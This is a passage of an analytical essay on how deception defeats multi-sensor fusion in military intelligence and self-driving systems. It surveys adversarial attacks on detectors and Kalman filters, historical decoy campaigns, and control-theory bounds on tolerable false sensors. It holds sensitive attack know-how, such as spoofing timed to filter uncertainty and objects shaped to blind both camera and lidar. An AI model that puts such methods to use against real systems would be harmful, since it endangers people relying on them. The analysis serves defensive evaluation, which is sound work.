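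Delaying genuine data can do as much damage as falsifying it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an attack called DejaVu, which delays data from one sensor so that the model combines measurements from different moments. Delaying the lidar data by one frame cut the detection score by 88.5 percent, and delaying the camera data by three frames cut a measure of tracking accuracy by 73 percent.

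### When a position filter rejects the honest sensor

One input can also determine the output of a fusion system that isn't a neural network. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied a Baidu system that locates a self-driving car by combining GPS, lidar and motion sensors. It used a Kalman filter, a standard statistical method that updates a running estimate with each new measurement. Many engineers believed that this combination would defeat GPS spoofing because GPS alone could not determine the result.

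The filter gives each measurement a weight that depends on how uncertain the measurement and the current estimate are. In one dimension the update is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate), with K = P / (P + R)

The filter also rejects outliers, usually any measurement that differs from the estimate by more than about 1.96 × √(P + R). P is the variance of the current estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and R is the variance of the measurement.

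A false measurement can move the filter's estimate further when that estimate is less certain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the satellite measurement and the current estimate each have a typical error of 10 centimetres. K is then 0.5 and the filter accepts a discrepancy of up to 28 centimetres, so a false measurement can move the estimate by at most 14 centimetres in one step. If the estimate's typical error grows to 30 centimetres, K rises to 0.9 and the limit to 62 centimetres, so one false measurement can move the estimate by up to 56 centimetres.

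Once false measurements have pulled the estimate far enough, the filter rejects accurate lidar positions as outliers, so a safeguard against bad data stops the lidar from correcting the error. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

Fusion did help most of the time. The team calculated the largest error that spoofing could cause from different starting moments in a recorded drive. In 71 percent of cases that error was less than 50 centimetres, while pushing the car off the road required more than 90. The failures occurred when sensor noise or algorithm errors had made the filter's estimate unusually uncertain.

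An adversary who can wait can strike when the system is most uncertain. The team designed an attack to find those periods and tested it on six recorded drives. With two minutes available and the best settings for each drive, at least 97 percent of attempts produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3 percent produced one large enough to put it in the opposite lane. When the team had to choose the settings in advance, the success rates were 84.2 percent for leaving the road and 80.7 percent for entering the opposite lane. A test that started each attack at a random moment would have missed most of this risk.

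### Do the results carry over to intelligence?

The driving studies give reasons for caution. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies in their review attacked one kind of sensor in isolation, that few examined fusion, and that real-world testing was limited. They reviewed only work on road vehicles, because drones and other robots often use quite different sensors. Satellites differ from cars even more than drones and other robots do.

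Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues set out the sceptical view in detail in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report whose latest references are from 2022. They considered an American system that searches for a valuable enemy asset using optical imagery, SAR and intercepted signals, while the enemy tries to hide the asset from the software. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implied, and that combining sensors would reduce the risk further.

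Cheng, Yang and Yu and their colleagues all relied on access to the model, which a real adversary may not have. But in a simple test by Zhang and colleagues, secrecy helped only a little. Their small image classifier was 73 percent accurate on normal pictures. An adversary with complete knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An adversary who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute, cut it to 18 percent.

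*GeoThreat* (2026) applies the same idea to large models that answer questions about overhead images. It develops attacks designed to transfer from a model the attacker has to one he doesn't. An agency that adapts a publicly available model may also give an adversary a better substitute to practise on than the RAND team allowed for.

Viewing distance is a stronger objection. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through open country while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Digital patterns added to the footage reduced detection almost to zero. Printed patterns confused the detectors at about 100 feet but stopped working above that because the camera could no longer resolve them. The team estimated that hiding something from much greater distances could take patterns at least the size of a football field. The printed patterns from the driving experiments are therefore unlikely to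 protect a moving launcher from satellites.

That limit applies to fine visual patterns, and other sensors have different limits. A metal corner reflector a foot wide can produce the radar return of an object with an area of 500 square metres. In the RAND team's simulation, adding reflectors to vehicles cut a SAR detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors restored it to 56 percent. The team considered reflectors a poor tactic because bright spots attract attention and the defender can adapt, but retraining helps only after someone has noticed the reflectors.

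Later radar research has tried to make attacks less conspicuous. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes a pattern that alters synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images without leaving obvious traces in the background. Detectors missed real objects, reported false ones or gave real ones low confidence. The published examples compare results on clean and altered images, which is weaker evidence than a trial with a real radar. They still give some reason to doubt that radar will stay reliable when optical imagery fails.

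The analysis of intercepted speech proved vulnerable to much cruder methods. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identified speakers correctly 82 percent of the time on average. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced its accuracy to 70 percent, but lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. Like the blurred cameras in the driving tests, this result suggests that an adversary can often succeed with ordinary degradation instead of an adversarial example. Camouflage netting or smoke may degrade optical satellite images in a similar way.

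An analyst can wait for another image, while a car must react at once. But satellites provide far fewer images than video. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even an attack that works 99 percent of the time would let video software identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the attack's failures are spread evenly over the frames, although a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which shows almost the same view. Even on that assumption, an analyst would need about 100 satellite images to expect one failure. With one pass every 24 minutes, the rate that Lieber and Press describe, those images would take 40 hours to collect, and a launcher can drive a long way in that time.

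Human review helps more against fabricated objects than against hidden ones. In the RAND scenario, people check the objects that the software reports. They may well recognise a phantom launcher, but they have no reason to look at an image in which the software has found nothing. The RAND team acknowledged that discovering a hidden launcher the software had missed would depend on luck, spot checks or statistical warnings.

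The most important difference is how the system combines its sources. Zhang and colleagues expected several sensors to defeat an attack on one of them, because a printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar or an intercept system. This RAND argument is sound where each sensor has its own detector and the system compares their conclusions, as its scenario assumes. In Cheng and colleagues' driving experiments, fused models missed their targets even though the patterns had no effect on the lidar. Those results are weak evidence about systems with separate detectors, or about traditional all-source analysis, but they become relevant when an agency replaces separate detectors with a feature-level model.

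*Towards Robust Optical-SAR Object Detection under Missing Modalities* (2025) names military reconnaissance as one use for detectors that combine overhead optical and radar images. It reports that most existing detectors assume both images are present and properly aligned, and become less effective when one is missing or degraded. Missing and degraded images are common in satellite work. An adversary could exploit this weakness, which developers have not removed even for ordinary use.

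*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) also tests attacks on one of several inputs, in this case overhead images. The models compare two images of the same place taken on different dates, and the adversary can alter the earlier image, the later one or both. American analysts exposed the disguised Soviet bunkers by comparing images over time, so a model that does this work would be a worthwhile target.

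The success rates from driving don't transfer to any of these systems, because distance, sensors and access all differ. An optical-radar detector is still vulnerable through the same mechanism, since it merges features in the same way as a camera-lidar one and usually learns from the same kind of normal examples. Testing on normal image pairs won't reveal the weakness, so before an agency counts such a detector as two sources, its developers need to corrupt each input in turn, leave the other intact, and compare the result with what the intact sensor finds alone.

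## The case that a capable deceiver controls several channels

A test that corrupts one input at a time measures resistance to single-source deception. It can't show how a system would behave if an adversary falsified several channels so that they agreed. The second half of Jones's Lemma, as given in the CIA's report on deception maxims, addresses that case: within limits, the more channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the victim is to believe the deception. This is consistent with the first half, because an extra channel makes deception harder until the deceiver controls it, and then makes the deception more believable.

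Heuer sees psychological support for the deception planners' rule of controlling as many channels as possible. Experiments suggest that people are more confident in a judgment based on a little consistent evidence than in one based on a larger body of evidence with some contradictions. On this view, the main purpose of controlling a channel is to stop it from contradicting the others.

### How agreement comes to favour the deceiver

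The earlier search for 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles shows that the effect doesn't depend on human psychology. Each of three channels flags 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of other vehicles, and the service acts only on vehicles that all three flag. Suppose the adversary adds 900 decoys. Each channel flags 90 percent of the decoys if they fool it and 10 percent if they don't.

| Channels the decoys fool | Decoys with three flags | All vehicles with three flags | Share that are real launchers |
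|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys present | 0 | 83 | 88% |
| One | 8 | 91 | 80% |
| Two | 73 | 156 | 47% |
| Three | 656 | 739 | 10% |

Each further channel that the decoys fool multiplies the number that get through by nine, so the deceiver gains most from the last one. Decoys that fool only one channel barely affect the result, which is the point Jones made about adding sensors. If the service then added a fourth channel that the deceiver could not fool, the number of decoys getting through would fall from 656 to about 66, but the service would also miss about seven more real launchers.

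An analyst who doesn't know about the decoys will still have 88 percent confidence in each of the 739 vehicles. The rule that protected the service from a one-channel decoy therefore now gives it high confidence in hundreds of false targets.

### Normandy and Kuwait

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion at the Pas-de-Calais, the shortest crossing from England. They invented an army group in south-east England and put a real general, George Patton, at its head. Double agents, whom Germany took for its own spies in Britain, reported the names, insignia and locations of its divisions. Signals units sent the radio traffic that such a force would produce while training, for German listening stations to pick up. The Allies also put dummy landing craft in harbours and estuaries for reconnaissance aircraft to photograph. The channels could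 confirm one another. If an agent reported a division near a certain town, German intercept operators could find what sounded like its headquarters transmitting there.

The Allies could also check whether the story was working, because British codebreakers were reading German messages that showed what German intelligence believed about the size and position of Allied forces. After the landings, Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks in case a second invasion came.

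The dummy craft probably mattered much less than the agents, because few German reconnaissance aircraft got through to southern England and Britain controlled every German spy there. Although Germany nominally had several intelligence disciplines, it depended heavily on one that Britain ran.

A contradiction may do little to expose a deception. Heuer retells how British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, hoping to make the others look more credible. The Germans refused to believe that he was disloyal, however blatant his behaviour.

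In early 1991, the American-led coalition preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait used real forces to mislead Iraq about where it would attack. Ships carrying thousands of Marines waited in the Gulf and rehearsed landings, and reporters watched some of the preparations. The fleet cleared mines, and battleships shelled the coast. Iraq kept several divisions facing the sea while the coalition's main armoured force moved west through the desert and attacked around the Iraqi flank.

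More sensors along the coast would not have helped Iraq, because the ships, guns and Marines were real and only the apparent intention to land was false. The evidence against a landing was hundreds of kilometres inland, where Iraq could hardly look because the coalition controlled the air. A deceiver who can send misleading evidence through some channels and block others, as the coalition did, doesn't need to falsify the data from every sensor the victim owns.

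Wirtz, writing on strategic denial and deception, includes broadcasters, diplomats, academic exchanges and travellers among the channels that deceivers use. He argues that such people are convincing because they seem to discover the information by accident during their ordinary work. An open-source collection system that gathers news reports would record many of these accounts as separate sources.

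### How often deception has worked

Whaley's data on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973 allow a rough estimate of how often deception succeeds in war. Surprise followed in 93 percent of the cases in which the attacker used deception, but in only about a third of those without it.

Deception also seemed to work more often when it fitted the victim's expectations. Of 131 deceptions, 110 reinforced something the victim already believed, and 106 of those achieved surprise. The other 21 tried to convince the victim of something he did not expect, and 17 achieved surprise.

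The CIA report urged caution about the sample. Historians are more likely to write about a battle that was decided by a trick than about one in which a minor ruse failed, and Whaley was looking for surprise and deception when he chose his cases. Attackers with the time and secrecy to plan a deception also have other advantages that make surprise easier. The comparison by expectation rests on only eight failures, four in each group. The figures also don't separate deceptions that used one channel from those that used several. They are evidence that deception usually worked in the wars Whaley studied, but only indirect evidence for the second half of Jones's Lemma.

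Heuer points out that people fit new information into what they already think, which helps to explain why expectations matter. Reports arrive one at a time, and no single report seems important enough to change anyone's mind. A deceiver who reinforces an existing belief can therefore make many mistakes and still be believed.

Training gives a model a partial equivalent of human expectations. A detector is more likely to report objects that were common in its training examples, especially in their usual surroundings. The Kalman filter that Shen and colleagues attacked explicitly predicts position, and an attacker who shifts a false position in small steps stays close to those predictions.

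Automated systems also differ greatly from human analysts. A detector that processes each image separately isn't influenced by earlier conclusions. If an agency learns that a source was false, its software can remove that source and recalculate, provided someone recorded which reports came from it. People find this hard. Heuer describes experiments in which subjects kept an impression even after researchers told them the evidence for it was invented. Because of these differences, Whaley's 106 successes out of 110, which involved human commanders, can't be used as a forecast for software.

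### Decoys for cameras, heat sensors and radar

The dummy landing craft of 1944 had to look right from an aircraft. A modern decoy may have to look right on a drone's camera, give off heat where a real vehicle has its engine, and return a similar radar echo. Builders can add a heater to produce the heat, and metallic fabric or reflectors to produce the echo.

Outsiders can check few of the figures on decoys from the war in Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those copies were meant to look genuine to drone cameras. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable decoys that it says also imitate heat and radar signatures, and in 2023 it said each cost between $10,000 and $100,000.

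Ukraine had reason to publicise its successes, and the company was selling a product. A missile that hits a decoy shows that someone believed the target was real, but not whether Russia had compared several sensors before firing. The ten missiles are therefore weak evidence that decoys defeat sensor fusion.

A large state could afford the deception in the example above. At Inflatech's prices, the 900 decoys would cost between $9 million and $90 million, plus the cost of the crews, transmitters and trucks needed to make them behave like a missile force.

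Chinese military writers discuss this kind of deception as a way to defeat an opponent's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* summarises a doctrine that targets data, algorithms and computing power. Operations against data include using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and even the vibration of its engine. Operations against algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Operations against computing power range from striking data centres to flooding the area with electromagnetic noise. The People's Liberation Army's newspaper argued that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

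Defense One also describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The commander of the defending side, Red, set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. The attacking side, Blue, selected these false targets with its sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and believed it had destroyed Red's artillery. Its firing gave away its positions, and exercise control then announced that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

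The explanation of the ruse comes from the commander who devised it, and an exercise can be arranged to teach a lesson. The example is still useful because the ruse combines several signatures and leads the enemy both to waste fire and to reveal where its guns are.

Chinese companies advertise equipment to match the doctrine. One sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. Another offers full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with moving parts that an operator controls remotely, and a third makes simulators that play back hostile radar and communications signals. Defense One gives no prices or independent test results for these products, so the advertisements show what Chinese firms think they can sell but little about how well the equipment works.

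Chinese military publications also warn that China's own commanders may become dependent on their software. They recommend adding deception to simulations so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

### One object that misleads two sensors

If an attack targets only one input, a better model might learn to rely on the others. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to remove that defence by designing one object that both sensors would miss.

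Stickers alter what a camera records but hardly affect lidar, and no one had shown that the lasers used to spoof lidar could fool camera-based detectors. Combining the two methods would cost more and need precise synchronisation. The team instead changed the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They began with a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone and simulated how each sensor would record it. An optimisation program then moved points on the model's surface by a few centimetres until neither detector reported the cone.

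The target systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware.AI, used decision-level fusion with fixed rules for combining the camera and lidar results. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object. When an attack succeeded, no rule for combining the detectors' outputs could have recovered the object.

The team digitally inserted cones, benches and toy cars into recorded road scenes, 100 for each type of object. At least 91 percent of attacks succeeded for every combination of object and detectors, and all the attacks with a cone succeeded. Random distortions of a similar size worked only 8 percent of the time, so the high success rate came from the design of the distortions and not merely from the cone looking damaged.

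Cao and colleagues' cone could make both the camera and lidar detectors fail at the same moment. Analyzing each sensor separately kept false camera features out of the lidar detector, as intended, but it didn't make the detectors' errors independent.

The physical evidence is more limited. On a model road, both detectors missed a printed cone at about one-seventh scale in 18 of 20 positions, though they had detected an ordinary cone in 19. The full-size test covered only lidar. The detector found a specially shaped cube in one of 108 measurements and an ordinary box in 84 of 99. The attackers also had full knowledge of the models. Objects designed for one pair of detectors still worked on other pairs about 75 percent of the time on average, although the pairs shared some components.

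In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tested a feature-level model instead. They simulated an object on a car's roof and optimised its shape and colours to hide the car or create phantom ones. A single design had to work for all the cars in a set of recordings. They compared designs aimed at the lidar input, the camera input or both, using the public KITTI recordings and a larger private set called XENITH.

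| Design of the rooftop object | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colours | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Aimed at lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Aimed at the camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Aimed at both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Attacking both sensors added about six percentage points on KITTI and almost nothing on XENITH. Most of the damage came through the camera. For this model, the experiment is better evidence that a fused system depends on its most exposed input than that an attacker must coordinate attacks on several sensors. The attack was also much less reliable than Cao and colleagues' cone, perhaps partly because one object had to work in many scenes.

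Training the model on such attacks, with an added step to suppress noise in the camera features, cut their success rate on XENITH from 49.8 to 10.8 percent. This defense worked better against attacks that hid cars than against those that created phantoms. Tu and colleagues caution that it may not protect against other kinds of attack.

A third experiment only simulated what successful signals might produce. Khan and colleagues proposed projecting an infrared image of a pedestrian into a car's camera while sending false pulses to the car's lidar. They built neither device. Instead, they pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and added a matching cluster of lidar points at the same place. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car farther away.

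Khan and colleagues show one result and don't claim that the attack is physically feasible. Sunlight and distance weaken the projection, filters on car cameras block much infrared light, and a beam that is too strong can saturate the sensor.

The paper describes its model, PointPillars, as a fusion model, but its background section lists PointPillars among detectors that use only lidar. If the model ignored the camera image, the experiment shows only that a lidar detector reports a pedestrian when lidar points are arranged like one. The experiment adds little to the case for coordinated deception until someone repeats it with a model that uses both camera and lidar data.

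Experiments that coordinate attacks on several sensors are rare. Khan and colleagues cite only four such studies in their review, and they attribute this partly to the difficulty of synchronising the attacks, which needs costly equipment and several kinds of expertise. Real deceivers face some of the same difficulties.

### When confusion is enough

The deceivers discussed so far want the system to accept a particular false story. RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that a side with something to hide may only need to make the combined data unintelligible. They start from a computer-generated picture that looked at first like a furnished room but contained no recognisable object. They ask whether a military could create the same effect across a battlefield with decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed genuine equipment.

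Geist and Blumenthal expect detectors of fake data to offer little protection, because such detectors need genuine examples for comparison. An adversary could add artificial-looking flaws to its real radio traffic so that authentic recordings appeared fake. AI-made images and documents could add to the confusion in open sources. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", software that would plan all this automatically.

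Their essay describes a possibility and reports no test. But the 900 decoys are a simple form of the idea that needs no AI. If the service knows that the decoys exist, cross-checking leaves it with no false belief but doesn't find the launchers. It has 739 vehicles with three flags, about 73 of them real, and it can't tell which from its three channels.

Crowding also makes reports harder to match. With ten vehicles and ten radio signals in one valley, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign one signal to each vehicle. Software can rule out many of them by position and timing, but large cases require approximations. Geist and Blumenthal report that current methods for tracking many objects with many sensors work fairly well when there is little noise or clutter, but get worse rapidly in harder conditions. They suggest that a deceiver could look for situations where the approximations fail.

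Confusing Germany would have been less useful to the Allies in 1944, because they needed German troops to stay in one particular place. Contradictory signals may also prompt the other side to send more sensors to the area.

### What makes coordination difficult

Deception takes more than money for decoys. Geist and Blumenthal point out that commanders often hesitate to use it because it diverts effort and resources from direct operations against the enemy. Using real forces makes a feint convincing but puts those forces in danger. In February 1991, two American warships struck mines while the fleet was clearing waters off Kuwait.

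How precisely a deceiver must time false signals depends on the system he is targeting. Khan and colleagues estimate that an attacker targeting a car must align false camera and lidar signals to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds, because the car is moving. Intelligence reports can be hours apart, so a deceiver rarely needs such precision, but he has to keep the story consistent for longer. A decoy launcher that never moves, leaves no tracks and stays equally warm all night may pass inspection in one set of images but fail over a week, as the disguise on the Soviet bunkers failed over ten years.

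The deceiver also needs to know whether the victim believes him. The Allies could check this by reading German messages, but few deceivers have that advantage. Heuer warns that planners overestimate how clear their false signals are, because they know what the signals are supposed to mean. The victim may miss some of them or give weight to a detail that the planners thought trivial.

In Ukraine, a side that uses decoys gets some feedback when the enemy fires a missile at one. In a peacetime search for launchers, nobody fires, so the adversary may never learn whether a decoy's radar echo fooled the other side's detector. Adding more decoys of the same design won't help if the detector rejects them all.

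Geist and Blumenthal say a deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it, and Heuer acknowledges that exposure can draw attention to the real plan. An intelligence service that recognises a set of coordinated signals can also search for the same combination elsewhere. Heuer thinks planners worry too much about leaks, but this is less reassuring if the victim's software recalculates without the exposed source.

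A deceiver is limited most by the channels he doesn't know about. The Allies knew which agents reported to Germany because they controlled them, and they could learn from decrypted messages what else reached German headquarters. An adversary who hides launchers today faces commercial satellites, secret collection programmes and passers-by with phones. He can prepare for the sensors he expects but has no reliable way to know how many others there are.

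## The case that protection holds up to a calculable number of false sensors

Neither the deceiver nor the analyst can be sure how many channels the deception has reached. Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and industrial processes from sensor readings, have worked out what the analyst can still conclude. For a well-understood system, they can calculate how many false sensors a particular set of sensors can tolerate.

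Interest in the problem grew after the discovery of Stuxnet, malware that attacked industrial control equipment. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) also mention, in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, that they and their co-workers had shown how to falsify the speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes, which can make the driver lose control. An engineer facing such an attacker can't count on false readings being small, random or easy to recognise. The theory therefore lets the attacker choose any values and limits only the number of sensors he can reach.

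### Several readings of one quantity

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a parked vehicle, and intact sensors make no errors. They read 10, 10, 10, 40 and 40 km. If at most two sensors are false, the distance must be 10 km, because a true distance of 40 km would require three false sensors. The attacker can pick any numbers for his two sensors, and the analyst will still recover the true distance.

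Now suppose there are only four sensors, which read 10, 10, 40 and 40, and again at most two are false. The distance could be 10 or 40, since each answer requires exactly two false sensors. A better rule for combining the readings wouldn't help, because the readings would be the same in both cases.

The analyst with four readings at least knows that something is wrong. Detecting false readings is easier than recovering the truth, because a single intact sensor is enough to produce a disagreement. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) proved in *On Redundant Observability* that a system can correct a given number of false sensors exactly when it can detect twice that number.

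| Sensors measuring the same quantity | False sensors it can detect | False sensors it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | up to 2 | 1 |
| 4 | up to 3 | 1 |
| 5 | up to 4 | 2 |
| 7 | up to 6 | 3 |

If every sensor is false and they all agree, there is nothing to detect.

The table shows how many sensors it takes to follow Jones's advice to add channels. Each new sensor lets the analyst detect one more false one, but correcting one more takes two new sensors. A deceiver who learns to falsify channels as fast as the other side adds them will therefore eventually falsify more than the analyst can correct. Detection alone may still be useful, because the system can hold back an automatic alert and send an analyst to look, even if it can't tell him where the launcher is.

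### A moving object and different kinds of sensor

Most targets move, and different sensors measure different things about them. Control theorists describe this with two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the object at time t, such as its position and velocity. The matrix A converts the state at one moment into the state at the next. The list y(t) holds one reading from each sensor, and the matrix C specifies what each sensor measures. The attack a(t) has one entry for each sensor, which is always zero if the sensor is intact.

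Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the attacker can reach at most s sensors and that this set doesn't change over time. The analyst knows A, C and an upper limit on the number of false sensors, but not which ones are false.

A system is observable if its sensors' readings over time are enough to determine its state, meaning that no two starting states would produce the same readings. Sparse observability is stricter, and a system is s-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any s sensors. The requirement covers every set of s sensors because the attacker chooses which ones to falsify.

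Shoukry and Tabuada proved that the analyst can always recover the exact state despite s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable, meaning that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2s are removed. The number doubles because the analyst has to rule out every other explanation of the readings, including those in which a completely different set of s sensors is false.

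The proof that the condition is sufficient supposes that two different states both explain the readings, with each explanation treating at most s sensors as false. Removing every sensor that either explanation treats as false removes at most 2s of them. Both explanations treat the remaining sensors as intact, so the remaining readings must fit both states. But the condition ensures that the system is still observable from those sensors, so they can't give the same readings for two different states. The two explanations therefore can't both exist.

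The condition is also necessary. Suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the others unable to distinguish state x from state x′. Divide the 2s sensors into a red group and a blue group of s each. If the real state is x, the attacker can make the red sensors read what they would read in state x′. All the readings are then consistent with two explanations: the state is x and the red sensors are false, or the state is x′ and the blue sensors are false. No method can reliably choose between them.

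If half or more of the sensors could be false, no method can guarantee recovery, however good the sensors are. In that case 2s is at least the total number of sensors, and removing that many leaves none to observe with.

Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, reached the same result through error-correcting codes, which let computers repair damaged data. Such codes make valid messages differ in so many places that a few errors can't turn one into another. In the same way, two different states must produce different readings on enough sensors. For systems without noise, the same limit holds even when the motion isn't linear.

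### Why counting sensors is not enough

Suppose an object moves along a straight road at constant velocity, and three sensors measure its position while two measure its velocity. The matrix A then adds the velocity to the old position to get the new one, and leaves the velocity unchanged. This system tolerates only one false sensor, although the half-the-sensors limit would allow two of the five to be false.

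A single position sensor can determine an object's whole state, because two successive positions also give its velocity. A velocity sensor can't determine the position, because two objects travelling at the same speed always give the same readings, even if one started at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 100.

The system tolerates one false sensor because removing any two sensors still leaves at least one position sensor. To tolerate two false sensors, it would have to remain observable after the removal of any four, but removing four could leave only a velocity sensor.

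An attacker who controls two sensors can exploit this. In the table, the object really starts at kilometre 0 and travels 10 kilometres per time step. The attacker makes two of the position sensors show an object that started at kilometre 100.

| Sensor | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (false) | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Position 2 (false) | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
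| Velocity 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Velocity 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Four of the five sensors fit the false position, and only three fit the true one. An analyst who prefers the explanation with the fewest false sensors will therefore choose the false position. The two velocity sensors are intact and accurate, but they would give the same readings whichever position was true. Adding velocity sensors would make the problem look worse, since with ten of them, 12 of the 13 sensors would fit the false position. Replacing the two velocity sensors with position sensors would let the system tolerate two false sensors.

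The attacker can't do the same with the velocity, because all five sensors provide information about it. The position sensors do so by showing how far the object has moved. Two false sensors are a minority, so the analyst can still recover the true velocity. The number of false sensors that a set can tolerate therefore depends on the question. A service that wants to know how many channels protect a judgment has to count those whose readings would differ between the true answer and the particular false one that the adversary wants it to believe.

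Hallyburton and colleagues' lidar attack worked for a similar reason, since the camera could not measure the distance they had falsified. The same count also helps explain why Baidu's positioning system was vulnerable to GPS spoofing. GPS and lidar each gave the car's position, while the motion sensors measured only how it was moving. With two sources of position, an estimator can detect that one is false but has no general way to tell which.

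### Finding the sensors that agree

The theorem guarantees that the readings determine the state, but the analyst still has to find it. With p sensors, the basic method is to take each possible group of p − s sensors, calculate the state that best fits the group's readings, and check whether that state reproduces all of them.

A group that passes this check gives the correct state even if the attacker controls one of its sensors. At most s of its members are false, so at least p − 2s are intact, and under the theorem's condition those alone determine the state. A false sensor can therefore agree with them only if its readings are correct.

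Mishra and colleagues tried this on a simulated system with five sensors, two of them false. Of the ten possible groups of three, only the group of intact sensors passed. But the number of groups grows quickly, to 3,003 with 15 sensors and five false ones, and to about 30 million with 30 sensors and ten false ones. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

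Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, shortened the search with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical rules. The solver starts with the rule that at most s sensors are false and selects which sensors to treat as false. A separate routine then fits a state to the remaining sensors. If their readings conflict, the routine looks for a small group that can't all be intact and adds a rule that at least one of them is false. The solver then makes a new selection that obeys all the rules so far.

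Conflicts that involve few sensors are the most useful. A rule that sensor 3 or sensor 8 is false eliminates every proposal that treats both as intact, while a rule about ten sensors eliminates far fewer. If up to seven of 15 sensors could be false and each sensor can determine the state alone, every conflict can be narrowed to a pair of sensors. This reduces the worst case in Shoukry and colleagues' analysis from 16,384 proposals to 105. If only five of the 15 could be false, the conflicts can involve six sensors, and the worst case is about 5,000 proposals whether or not the conflicts are narrowed.

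The method can be much faster in typical cases than in the worst case. Mishra and colleagues adapted it to noisy sensors and tested it with a third of the sensors false. With 15 sensors, their version was about ten times faster than trying every group.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle in a launcher search, because only a few channels observe each vehicle. Checking ten groups for each of 10,000 vehicles takes only 100,000 small calculations. Deciding which reports belong to which vehicle can be much harder.

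The theorem describes what the best method can achieve. A trained model may do much worse, as Yang and colleagues' three-input models did when only one input was corrupted. Even a perfect search for the inputs that agreed would have guaranteed the right answer only if each input alone was enough to determine it.

### What changes when sensors are noisy

Real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody interferes with them, so the analyst has to allow for some difference between readings. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within that allowance.

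Suppose the vehicle is 10 kilometres away and intact sensors can be wrong by up to 1 kilometre. Two intact sensors read 9.8 and 10.4, and a false one reads 11.6. A true distance of 10.7 would be within 1 kilometre of all three readings, so the analyst has no reason to suspect an attack. The average of the three is 10.6, half a kilometre more than the average of the two intact readings.

Lee and colleagues showed that the damage from such small falsehoods is limited. Their test compares each reading with the value that best fits them all, which in this example is the average. With three sensors, it raises an alarm if any reading is more than about 1.7 kilometres from the average. If there is no alarm and at least one sensor is intact, the average must be within about 2.7 kilometres of the truth. The attacker can therefore shift the vehicle's estimated position slightly, but can't move it to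 another valley without triggering the alarm.

Mishra and colleagues considered random noise with no fixed maximum, where a single large error could be due to chance. Their method checks whether the readings from a group of sensors stay consistent, over a long period, with the Kalman estimate computed from them. Random errors average out, but a false signal large enough to spoil the estimate leaves a lasting mismatch.

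With enough readings, the resulting error is almost certainly no greater than the error from the least informative group of p − s intact sensors. No method can guarantee a lower error, because the attacker could make the s sensors he controls useless by having them read zero. The guarantee doesn't specify in advance how many readings are enough. This is a bigger problem for satellites, which provide few images, than for a car's sensors, which can collect thousands of readings in minutes.

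### When too many sensors are false

Beyond the limit, the analyst is no longer guaranteed a single answer but may still be able to narrow the possibilities. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, summarise earlier results on how many states remain plausible. A 2s-sparse observable system has exactly one plausible state. A system that is only s-sparse observable has a finite number, and one that falls short of s-sparse observability can have infinitely many.

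For the object on the road, with three position sensors and two velocity sensors, this gives:

| False sensors the analyst allows for | Can he detect a false position? | Positions that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | up to 3 |
| 3 | No | unlimited |

If two sensors could be false, the object is at one of the positions that the three position sensors show. If three could be false, all the position sensors might be wrong, and the velocity sensors can't rule out any place on the road.

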